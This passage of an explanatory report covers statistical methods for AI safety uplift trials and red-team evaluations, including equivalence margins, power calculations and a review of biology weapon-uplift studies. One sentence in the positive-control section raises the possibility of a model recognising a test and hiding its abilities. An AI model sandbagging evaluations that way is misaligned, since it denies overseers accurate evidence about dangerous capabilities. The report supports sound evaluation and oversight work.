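Lakens describes four possible outcomes when researchers test both for a difference and for a negligible effect. With the variances of the running example and a margin of 5 points, they could look like this:

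| Tasks | Measured uplift | Significantly above zero | Upper bound | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | No | 13.5 points | Undetermined |
| 848 | 0 points | No | 2.9 points | Uplift is below the margin |
| 848 | 4 points | Yes | 6.9 points | Uplift is real and may exceed the margin |
| 3,000 | 2 points | Yes | 3.6 points | Uplift is real but below the margin |

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured how a model's scores on safety benchmarks change when the model works inside agent software. One common method, ReAct, had a statistically significant effect, but it was within the margin of 2 points either way that the study treated as negligible.

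### One-sided and two-sided claims

A release decision usually requires only the upper bound, because making attackers less capable is not a reason to withhold a model. Two-sided equivalence is the stronger claim that the true difference lies between −m and +m. It is appropriate when the goal is to show that two systems perform equally well, such as a cheaper model and the one it replaces.

The usual method is to run two one-sided tests (TOST), each at the 5% level. Both succeed when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −m and +m. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the 95% interval instead, which is stricter because it is equivalent to running each test at the 2.5% level.

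For a one-sided claim with 80% power and a true uplift of zero, the number of tasks is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × V / m²

where V is the variance of one paired difference, 0.27 in the running example with one run per arm. Two-sided equivalence requires 1.282 in place of 0.842. A study with 80% power can fail 20% of the time, but a two-sided test can fail in either direction, which leaves only 10% for each.

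| Margin | One-sided, 1 run per arm | One-sided, 5 runs per arm | Two-sided, 1 run per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 167 | 49 | 232 |
| 5 points | 668 | 193 | 925 |
| 2 points | 4,174 | 1,206 | 5,781 |
| 1 point | 16,693 | 4,823 | 23,123 |

These task counts are too low if the true uplift is above zero, because the study must then distinguish that uplift from the margin. The margin minus the true uplift replaces m in the one-sided formula. With a 5-point margin and one run per arm, a true uplift of 2 points raises the requirement from 668 tasks to 1,855, and a true uplift of 4 points raises it to 16,693.

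Using 0.842 for the two-sided case is an easy mistake. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives tables for developers who shrink a model to make it cheaper and want to show that its accuracy has not changed. The tables are for two-sided equivalence with a true difference of zero, but they use 0.842, so the actual power is about 60%, not the stated 80%. Lakens gives the correct formula, as does Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*.

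Singh's sample sizes therefore need to be about 39% larger. For MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the requirement at a 2-point margin rises from 2,164 questions to about 3,000. Detecting a difference as large as the margin would take about 2,750 questions, which is fewer than certifying equivalence takes, although Singh states the opposite. Singh's most important finding, which does not depend on the formula, is that none of 16 published claims that a compressed model matches the original had a numerical margin set in advance.

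### Who should set the margin

Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the data can always pass the test by setting it just above the upper bound. A margin set in advance may also be poorly justified. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) compared ways of organising AI agents on 40 tasks with a margin of 10 points, but had no deployment cost or power calculation to justify it. The measured differences were about 10 points and the tests failed, but they might have passed with a margin of 20.

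When there is no practical threshold for a negligible effect, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the study has the resources to detect. This is a poor rule for safety. A study of 100 tasks with one run per arm has a minimum detectable effect of 14.6 points, so a developer with a small budget could call an uplift of 14 points negligible.

The advice that comes with *baymedr*, a statistical package for clinical trials, is to leave the choice of margin to experts in the field or regulatory guidelines, since it is not a statistical question. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) recommends a smaller margin when a wrong action is much worse than a review. Vaccaro and colleagues want regulators to set the levels of uplift that trigger closer oversight. It is better for a regulator or another independent body to set the margin for dangerous capabilities, because the developer benefits from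 a wide one.

The main objection is that nobody knows how points on a test convert into real attacks. For a rough sense of scale, suppose 200 people a year attempt some attack, and a regulator will accept at most one additional success every ten years. The margin is then one in 2,000 attempts, or 0.05 percentage points, which is far below anything in the table above.

### When nobody succeeds

A study of a very hard task may record no successes in either arm. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. An exact bound avoids this error. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

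upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 30 assisted attempts in a trial fail, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the assisted success rate is 9.5%. Uplift cannot exceed the assisted success rate, so the trial can rule out only uplifts above 9.5 percentage points. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that works for any confidence level. At 99% confidence, the bound is 14.2%.

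If none of n attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n, a common shortcut called the rule of three. Ruling out a success rate of 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success, and ruling out the 0.05% in the regulator's example takes about 6,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug studies and adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm.

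Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to tests that try to provoke harmful answers. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the upper bound on the true rate is 0.57%. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a test of this size will produce no harmful answers 59% of the time. A clean result is therefore strong evidence about common harms but weak evidence about rare ones. It shifts the odds toward a harm rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of nearly 14, but toward 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3.

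All of these bounds assume independent attempts. If ten people make three attempts each, correlation between the same person's attempts could raise the bound for 30 attempts to as much as 26%.

Stronger tests can help more than extra attempts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a skilled team would extract harmful output from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign by that team is as informative as about 4,400 harmless answers in a test where the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. However, someone has to estimate the team's success rates.

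### Floors, ceilings and careless studies

If a task is too hard, its completion rate can hide substantial help from AI. Suppose a project has 12 steps, all of which must succeed, and AI raises the chance of completing each from 50% to 70%. The chance of finishing the project rises from 0.02% to 1.4%, well within a 5-point margin. If a later model raises the chance per step to 90%, the completion rate rises to 28%. The small uplift in the first study would have been real, but it would have given no warning of this increase, whereas scores for individual steps would have.

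Tasks that are too easy also hide help, because they leave few failures for AI to prevent.

Careless work also pushes the measured uplift towards zero. Suppose AI adds 7 points for people who use it, but 20% of the group with access ignore it and 10% of the control group use it secretly. The measured uplift will average 7 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 4.9 points, just inside the margin. These faults make it harder for a study to show a benefit, but easier for one to support a claim of safety.

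One safeguard is a positive control, a condition in which the researchers know the help works. In a trial with people, an additional group could receive expert advice, though this would cost more money. If that group does no better than the controls, the trial probably could not have detected uplift from AI either. Kaur recommends testing the procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability, and notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the results. Even if the procedure works on this reference model, it may fail on a model that recognises the test and hides its abilities.

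### Ratios when the control rate is near zero

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to express uplift as a ratio, which is easy to understand and which researchers can compare across tasks with different scores. When nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a sign that the model has given people a new capability.

In a small trial, an infinite ratio between the success rates with and without AI may only be a sign of luck. If the true success rate is 3% with or without AI and each group has 30 people, there is a 24% chance that nobody in the control group succeeds but at least one person with AI does. Finite ratios can also be very imprecise. In groups of the same size, three successes with AI and one without give a ratio of 3, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.3 to 27.

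The meaning of a ratio also depends on the control rate. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect of safety concern, but a success rate cannot increase fivefold if it is already above 20%. A margin in percentage points can allow a large relative increase when the control rate is low. For example, an increase from 0.1% to 4% is within a 5-point margin, although success has become 40 times as likely. Researchers should publish both success rates with their intervals. When the control rate is close to zero, they can set the margin for the success rate with AI instead of for the ratio.

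### When a small average hides a large effect

Suppose a model raises the success rate by 60 percentage points for the 5% of novices who have some laboratory training and does nothing for the rest. The average uplift is 3 points. A large enough trial would correctly show that the average is below 5 points, but the danger comes from the few people the model helps. A trial of 400 novices would include about 20 with laboratory training, ten in each arm. Even if all ten with AI failed, the true success rate for trained novices using AI could be as high as 26%.

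An average over a random sample of tasks may also understate the danger, because attackers would choose the task on which AI helps most. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, studied plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks separately, and only the radiological plans met their criteria for material uplift.

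Researchers can name the groups and tasks of greatest concern before the study and calculate a separate upper bound on uplift for each. One objection is that small groups give wide bounds, so with enough groups no model would pass. Recruiting many people from one or two high-risk groups is better than dividing a general sample into many small groups.

### Weighing a missed danger against a false alarm

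With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a study has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and a 20% chance of missing an effect of the size it was designed to detect. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in safety research, missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend at least 95% power, lenient corrections for multiple comparisons, and equivalence tests whenever a result is not significant. In the running example, detecting a 5-point uplift with 95% power takes 1,404 tasks, compared with 848 at 80% power.

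*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new claims, which makes a real uplift harder to detect. With 848 tasks, it reduces the power to detect a 5-point uplift from 80% to about 50%. This level is reasonable for a claim that AI makes workers more productive, but a test for danger that used it would miss about half of true uplifts of that size.

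Gupta and colleagues also put the burden of proof on the danger. They count uplift as material only if at least one measure of plan quality meets three conditions:

- The increase is significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction.
- The increase is at least 10% of the measure's range.
- The increase appears both when people write a plan with AI and when they use AI to revise a plan they wrote without it.

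If AI truly improved a measure by exactly 10% of its range, the measured increase would fall below 10% about half the time in either comparison. Under this rule, "no material uplift" therefore means that the study did not prove a danger. After adding safeguards, the researchers retested the model and it no longer exceeded the thresholds, but a smaller retest would have been easier to pass.

A test against a margin allows at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a model safe, and low power makes a harmless model more likely to fail. The objection is that false alarms also do harm by delaying models that could help doctors or people defending against attacks. Kaur answers by stating how harmful each error is. If releasing a dangerous model is L times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, release is justified only when the odds of danger are at most 1 in L.

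If L is 100 and the odds start even, the evidence must shift them by a factor of 100. If the choice is between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, this takes 915 prompts without a harmful answer. For rates of 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes about 92,000. People will disagree about L and the starting odds, but stating both values shows where they disagree.

### Bayesian estimates and stated bounds

A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior, a distribution expressing the analyst's earlier beliefs, to give the probability that the uplift exceeds the margin. That probability is closer than a p-value to what a decision-maker wants to know. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, distinguishes methods that test for the absence of any effect, such as Bayes factors, from those that test for the absence of a meaningful effect, such as equivalence tests and credible intervals. A safety claim usually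 needs only the absence of a meaningful effect.

Bayesian estimates depend on the prior, so a developer could make a model look safer by choosing a sceptical one. For the 5-point uplift measured on 100 tasks, a bell-curve prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points gives a 24% probability that the true uplift exceeds 5 points. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the probability is 47%. More data largely removes the problem. If 848 tasks gave a measured uplift of zero, the probability would be below 0.3% with either prior.

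A simpler option is to publish the upper bound without declaring the uplift negligible. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, gives the tightest margin its data support, so the researchers don't choose the margin themselves. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such numbers "exclusion bounds" and does not treat them as proof of equivalence. One of its replications, with 33 observations, could exclude only effects larger than 0.43 standard deviations, and the paper describes that result as inconclusive.

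A stated bound lets each reader apply a different margin and makes a weak study easy to recognize. But it accounts only for sampling error, so it would not reveal that the participants were careless or the tasks too hard. A developer can also call any bound acceptable after seeing it, unless a rule was fixed in advance. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. They also ask what evidence would prove a developer's conclusions wrong, and whether the developer registered those conditions beforehand.

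## How safety uplift trials with people were designed and powered

Trials that test whether AI helps people do dangerous work are expensive, because each observation requires a person to work for hours or weeks. The earliest trials had so few participants that they could have detected only large effects.

### The 2024 trials

In 2024, three organisations published controlled trials on attack planning, a year after a classroom exercise that had no control arm. RAND asked teams to plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and some with a language model as well. OpenAI compared people who had GPT-4 and the web with people who had only the web. Anthropic tested two versions of Claude 3 in a three-arm trial. Gupta and colleagues list the samples and results in a comparison of uplift studies. The detectable effects in the last column assume equal arms, a 5% significance level and 80%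 power.

| Trial | Sample | Result | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 15 teams | No significant difference in plan viability (p = 0.64) | at least 1.6 standard deviations |
| OpenAI | 50 experts and 50 students | At most mild uplift, not significant after correction | 0.8 standard deviations within each group |
| Anthropic | 30 experts | No significant uplift | 1.3 standard deviations |

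An effect of 1.3 standard deviations would lift a typical participant above about 90% of the control group. Help that moved people from the middle of the group to the top third would be worrying, and all three trials would probably have missed it. RAND's figure is a lower limit because its 15 teams included several types, which left fewer for the main comparison. OpenAI's figure is too low for its corrected tests.

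### Five people per arm

Later trials moved into the laboratory, since planning an attack is different from carrying one out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had no laboratory experience. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Each had two attempts at a harmless three-day procedure, and an instrument then checked whether they had made the intended product.

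The check confirmed the product for three of the five people with ChatGPT and two of the five without it, a difference of 20 percentage points (95% interval from about −32 to +60). On the first attempt alone, three people with ChatGPT and one without it finished all three days (p = 0.52).

With five people per arm, Fisher's exact test, the counterpart of McNemar's test for separate groups, is significant at the 5% level only if the numbers of successes in the two arms are 4 and 0, 5 and 0, or 5 and 1. Counts of 4 and 1 give p = 0.21. If ChatGPT had raised the true success rate from 20% to 80%, the pilot would have had only a 38% chance of reaching significance. Even if nobody could succeed without ChatGPT, the success rate with it would have to be about 83% for the pilot to have 80% power.

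Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot was underpowered. It was also weak as a test of uplift because an expert helped participants who got stuck. This help kept them moving through the procedure, but it gave the control arm advice that a novice working alone would lack.

### Many questions and few people

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got a far more precise result from 57 novices by testing them on a computer. Ten people without a science background worked through 206 questions from six test sets, alternating between having AI models and only the internet. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, were each assigned to one condition and typically did one long task.

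Participants with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than those without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. These appear to be odds ratios, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a ratio of about 3.5. From a baseline of 5%, the interval corresponds to an accuracy with AI of 12% to 27%, an uplift of 7 to 22 points.

The width of the interval implies that the study could detect an odds ratio of about 2, such as an increase from 5% to just under 10%. It could do so because it asked many questions, but the same ten people answered most of them. If uplift varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average over ten people would estimate the uplift for novices in general with a standard error of at least 3.2 points, however many questions they answered.

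When the ten participants moved to a question without AI, they also remembered what they had learned from it. This carryover would make the measured uplift too small, so it cannot explain the large gain.

Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight test sets. The exception was a long virology task, on which people scored 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI added little because everyone had received the key scientific paper. They may be right, but only 15 people attempted the task, so the comparison could have missed an effect of 1.5 standard deviations.

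### A large trial in which almost nobody finished

The research organisation Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomised 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, to work with or without AI models for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Both arms had the internet. Participants attempted five laboratory tasks that represented the steps of making a virus but used safe substitutes. They received safety training but no technical instruction.

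The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing a core sequence of three tasks. The p-values in the table come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a difference in favour of AI.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, everyone | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 | 0.059 |
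| Cell culture, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The core-sequence ratio has an interval of 0.24 to 2.62, and the corresponding difference is −1.4 points, with an interval of about −10 to +7. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against an uplift of more than 7 points on these tasks, but it is compatible with AI more than doubling a novice's small chance of success. Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect a benefit, not to test the uplift against an equivalence margin.

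Hong and colleagues' trial had too few successes, although its size seemed adequate when they planned it. They expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to finish the core sequence, and about 75 people per arm would have given 90% power to detect that difference. Experts and skilled forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. At the control rate observed in the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated the power at 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3.

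With five successes in the control arm, the AI arm would have needed at least 13 for a significant result. By the usual formula, the trial had 80% power only if the true success rate with AI was at least about 20%, three times the control rate. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with the originally intended 90% power would take about 350 people per arm.

The cell culture result is suggestive. It is significant only among people who attended at least 35 sessions, and it was one of four secondary outcomes, which Hong and colleagues chose not to correct for multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction would raise the p-value from 0.025 to 0.10. They write that AI improved performance on this task, but the full-sample result does not support a claim that strong.

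A Bayesian model fitted to all five tasks together estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Five tasks are too few to estimate well how much the effect varies from task to task, so the interval for a new task depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

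The AI arm was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. This is much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people appear at every step and must pass the early steps to reach the later ones. If the AI arm happened to contain a few more capable people, it would lead at almost every step. A separate analysis counted each person's furthest step once per task and estimated the probability that AI helped at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. This is moderate evidence that AI helps novices get further.

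### Experts as graders

Nobody can let participants carry out an attack, so a trial that covers the whole course of one has to grade written plans. The study by Gupta and colleagues at Amazon, with 527 participants, is the largest of this kind. They call their rules Threshold Exceedance Criteria, and these cover three matters that a developer should settle before the trial:

- who counts as a non-expert, with a minimum and a maximum level of training for each type of weapon
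- which stages of an attack the plan must cover, and how much harm it must aim at
- what increase in the quality of plans counts as material

The last of these is the test described in the previous section, which only the radiological plans passed.

For each type of weapon, Gupta and colleagues formed three groups of about 45 people. One group wrote a plan using only the internet, another wrote one with the model, and the third wrote one without the model, then revised it with the model in a second session. This gives one estimate of uplift for writing a plan from scratch and another for improving an existing plan.

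The first comparison is between about 45 assisted plans and about 90 unassisted ones, enough to detect an effect of about 0.5 standard deviations at the 5% level. Gupta and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, which would raise the minimum detectable effect to about 0.7 standard deviations if there were 20 measures. The trial was more sensitive than the 2024 trials but could still have missed a moderate effect.

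The second comparison had no control group that revised its plans without the model, so any improvement includes the benefit of four more hours and a fresh look. Because the rule requires an increase in both comparisons, this benefit alone can't cause a false alarm. That requirement also makes the rule harder to meet, and for at least one type of weapon the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions.

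Another criterion is whether assisted plans are reliable enough to work. Experts estimate each plan's chance of success, and the average must exceed the share of known historical plots that reached the same stage. This does not measure uplift, because it uses only plans written with the model, and unassisted plans might pass too. Some thresholds are also based on very few events. The threshold for delivering a radiological weapon is 7% (3 of 42 cases), with a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 19.5%.

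### Trials in system cards

Developers also run uplift trials before releasing a model and report them in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic gave the control group only basic internet resources. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. According to the comparison by Gupta and colleagues, people scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4, compared with the factor of 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned in the previous section. Groups of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 1.3 to 1.5 standard deviations.

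Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the two models concludes that the company could not rule out a dangerous level of uplift from Opus 4, so it released the model under stricter safeguards. A small trial can reasonably support that decision, because a large increase justifies precautions even when the estimate is uncertain. A small, uncertain increase would not have justified dropping them.

Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes two biology trials with people. One measured critical failures in the plans participants wrote for a virology task. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the card, reports an average of 4.3 failures for participants using Mythos Preview and 6.6 for those using the earlier Opus 4.6. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a wiki page about the model, reports 11.6 for the control group.

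The strength of this evidence depends on the number of people in each group and how much their results varied. With ten people per group, the gap of 2.3 failures between the two models would be significant if individual results had a standard deviation of 2. If the standard deviation were 5, the gap would be only about one standard error and not significant. The gap of 7.3 between Mythos Preview and the control group would be significant in either case.

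It is harder to put an interval on judgments by a few experts. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model's chemical and biological risk, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably cannot replace the specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. But it notes that the conclusion may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. If one in three experts could get serious help from a model, a random group of three would include none of them about 30% of the time.

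### People, tasks, graders and answers

Experimenters can measure an agent's run-to-run variance separately by having it attempt the same task many times. In most of these trials, however, each person attempts a task once, in one arm, so the spread of results combines four sources of variation that each need a different remedy.

People differ in ability, patience and prior knowledge. Only more participants, or an adjustment for a test taken before the trial, reduces this part.

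Tasks differ in how much AI can help with them. A trial built on one scenario or laboratory procedure cannot measure this variation, and adding participants does not reduce it. In Zhang and colleagues' results, AI raised the average score on one test set from 0.10 to 0.41 but made no clear difference on the long virology task.

Graders disagree about the same plan. Gupta and colleagues had two technical and two operational experts score every plan, and added another if two scores were at least 3 points apart on an 11-point scale. Suppose people's true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and a single grade adds an error with a standard deviation of 20. The variance of a measured score is

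15² + 20²/g

where g is the number of graders. It falls from 625 with one grader to 425 with two and 325 with four, so four graders nearly halve the number of participants needed. Further graders help less and less, because the 225 from differences between people remains. Each grader should also score plans from both arms, so that a strict grader lowers both averages equally.

Graders who aren't told which arm a plan came from may still guess from its style. In Zhang and colleagues' study, answers written with AI were about 38 words longer and more often contained step-by-step lists. Gupta and colleagues had staff remove remarks that revealed use of the model, but style is hard to remove. If graders reward fluent text, the measured uplift will be too high. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by testing physical samples, mixed across the arms.

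The model's answers also vary, because people ask different questions and the model samples its replies at random. One participant may get sound advice and another may get wrong advice stated confidently. With one attempt per person, a trial can't separate this variation from differences in skill, and the variation averages out only as more people take part. A mistake that the model makes with everyone lowers the whole AI arm's results however many people take part, though the next model may not make it.

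### Separate groups and unplanned AI use

Most of these trials use separate groups to avoid carryover. Someone who has spent eight weeks learning laboratory skills with AI cannot become a novice again for the control condition. Zhang and colleagues could alternate conditions for part of their sample because each question was short and different from the last. With separate groups, differences in ability between participants no longer cancel out, which is one reason that trials with ten people per arm have so little power to detect an effect.

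The comparison also depends on participants using the AI in the arm that allows it and not using it in the other. In the previous section's example, some participants with access didn't use the AI and some without access used it secretly, which cut the measured uplift to 70% of its true size. Keeping the same power would then take about twice as many participants (1/0.7² ≈ 2).

Hong and colleagues blocked AI services on the study's devices and network. Four of the 76 people in the control arm still reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change any conclusions. Use by 5% of the arm could reduce the measured effect by only about a twentieth. Zhang and colleagues logged every request on their own platform but could not rule out AI use elsewhere. Most participants on the written tasks worked on site for an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason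 to cheat.

Low use in the AI arm may matter more. In the Active Site trial, participants' total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and 40% never uploaded an image. Heavier users did not succeed significantly more often at cell culture, but the interval for the odds ratio (0.71 to 2.73) is compatible with a substantial benefit. Participants also chose how much to use the models, so the comparison could not show whether heavier use helped. Heavy users might have been the people who were struggling.

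Of the 153 participants, 25 left early or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues kept them in the main analysis, which preserves the balance created by randomisation. If AI did not help these 25, including them would reduce the measured uplift by about a sixth.

As AI spreads, a control arm without AI becomes a less realistic comparison. Zhang and colleagues had to steer people away from the AI summaries in Google's search results. An attacker today has those summaries and many older models, so the uplift from one new model could be smaller than it would be over an internet without AI.

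### Mechanisms or significance

Based on their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies", because people and circumstances vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They want researchers to record which mistakes people make at each stage, how they use the AI model and where its advice fails, and to give these observations as much weight as the quantitative results.

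Their best example comes from an early version of the study, in which volunteers used a form of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. An observer can notice a fault like this by watching only a few participants. One possible safeguard it suggests is to have models refuse to give instructions for certain equipment.

Small trials are good at finding common problems. If half of all users run into a problem, the chance that at least one of five participants does is 97%. If one user in ten does, the chance is 41%. Five participants are too few to show how common the problem is or whether it changes who succeeds.

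Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest a rule of thumb for the size of the AI arm. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they would start with about 100 people, to detect successes that happen 1% of the time. But the chance of giving up is not the chance of success. And with a 1% success rate, a group of 100 people would have no successes 37% of the time. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of at least one success requires about 300 people, and one success would still not show that AI was responsible.

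Developers need yes-or-no answers from these trials, although the argument for description assumes that nobody does. Anthropic chose stricter safeguards for Opus 4, and Amazon changed its model after the radiological result. These decisions require an estimate of the uplift and its uncertainty, which a list of observed mistakes cannot provide.

The Active Site trial shows how the two approaches can support each other. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks to examine a planning step that was done entirely on a computer and had to be right before one of the laboratory tasks could work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI arm as having requested the right materials. They found from the notebooks that only 29 had used a workable plan, and 12 of them completed the task.

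The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) under the earlier count. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that wrong advice from the models may explain part of the null result, which some readers had attributed to a lack of practical skill.

The 41% success rate among people who planned correctly is probably too high as a forecast for everyone. Those people may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and a better model would not make the others more careful. If all 60 people who requested materials had planned correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12, but 25 is better treated as an upper limit. Still, the reanalysis shows what a better model would have to do differently, which the comparison between arms could not show.

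A trial can serve both purposes if its designers plan for them. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the work into segments that everyone can attempt, even if they failed an earlier one. This shows where people fail and provides more data on the later stages. They also recommend a task that very few people can finish without AI. As the Active Site trial showed, such a task helps only if people with AI can finish it, and the best way to check this is a pilot with both arms.

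### How quickly results go out of date

The RAND trial published in 2024 used models from the summer of 2023. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. By November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues had reported that current models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled poorly written questions much better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift.

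If an older model gave novices substantial help, newer models very probably do too unless safeguards prevent it, but a null result for an older model is only weak evidence about newer ones.

The available models can change during a trial. GPT-5 came out six weeks into the eight-week Active Site trial and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week, and participants could use both. Zhang and colleagues were halfway through data collection when Claude Opus 4 was released, though only 11% of their participants used it. Adding new models matches what real users would do, but the estimate then covers a mixture of models. Keeping the models fixed gives a clearer result, but they may be obsolete by the time it is published.

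Romero-Severson and colleagues propose running a few large trials to find the steps where AI makes a difference, then turning those steps into automated tests for every new model. These tests would be much faster than repeating the trials. But a model's score when working alone can be a poor guide to how much it helps people. On one molecular biology test in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the best model working alone scored 0.49, while novices with AI scored 0.25. Researchers would still need to run new trials from time to time to check whether novices had learned to get more out of the models.

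The question a trial needs to answer can also change. According to the outside review of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons, and its assessments now concentrate on whether a model can replace or greatly speed up experts. Trials with novices cannot test that, and Gupta and colleagues excluded people with advanced training because such people already have much of the necessary knowledge.

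### Reporting standards

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers tests in which a model answers questions about chemistry and biology. Its main checklist does not apply to trials with people, for which an appendix offers only preliminary guidance, but many of the checklist's requirements would be just as useful for those trials. Under the checklist, developers should report the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the results. They should also describe any human graders and how well the graders agreed, and explain how they recruited and motivated any people who served as a baseline.

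Under STREAM, developers should also report how long they allowed for interpreting the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed with the interpretation. Some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving these to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from that body. Gupta and colleagues note that no model report satisfied the standard.

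*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* does cover trials with people, and its guidelines rest on five principles:

- The outcome must measure the ability of interest and not something that AI merely makes look better.
- The difference between the arms must be due to AI, which requires checks for secret use, dropouts and model updates.
- The researchers must say which people, tasks and models the result applies to.
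- The statistical evidence must be strong enough for the claim.
- Other people must be able to see what the researchers did and repeat the analysis.

On the fourth principle, the guidelines fall between the two sides of the dispute over significance. They recommend a strict level of 0.005 for new claims, but also ask researchers to focus on the effect size and its interval, and to check whether the result holds under other reasonable analyses. Under the Active Site trial's original assumptions, a two-sided test at 0.005 with 90% power would have required about 140 people per arm, nearly twice as many as planned.
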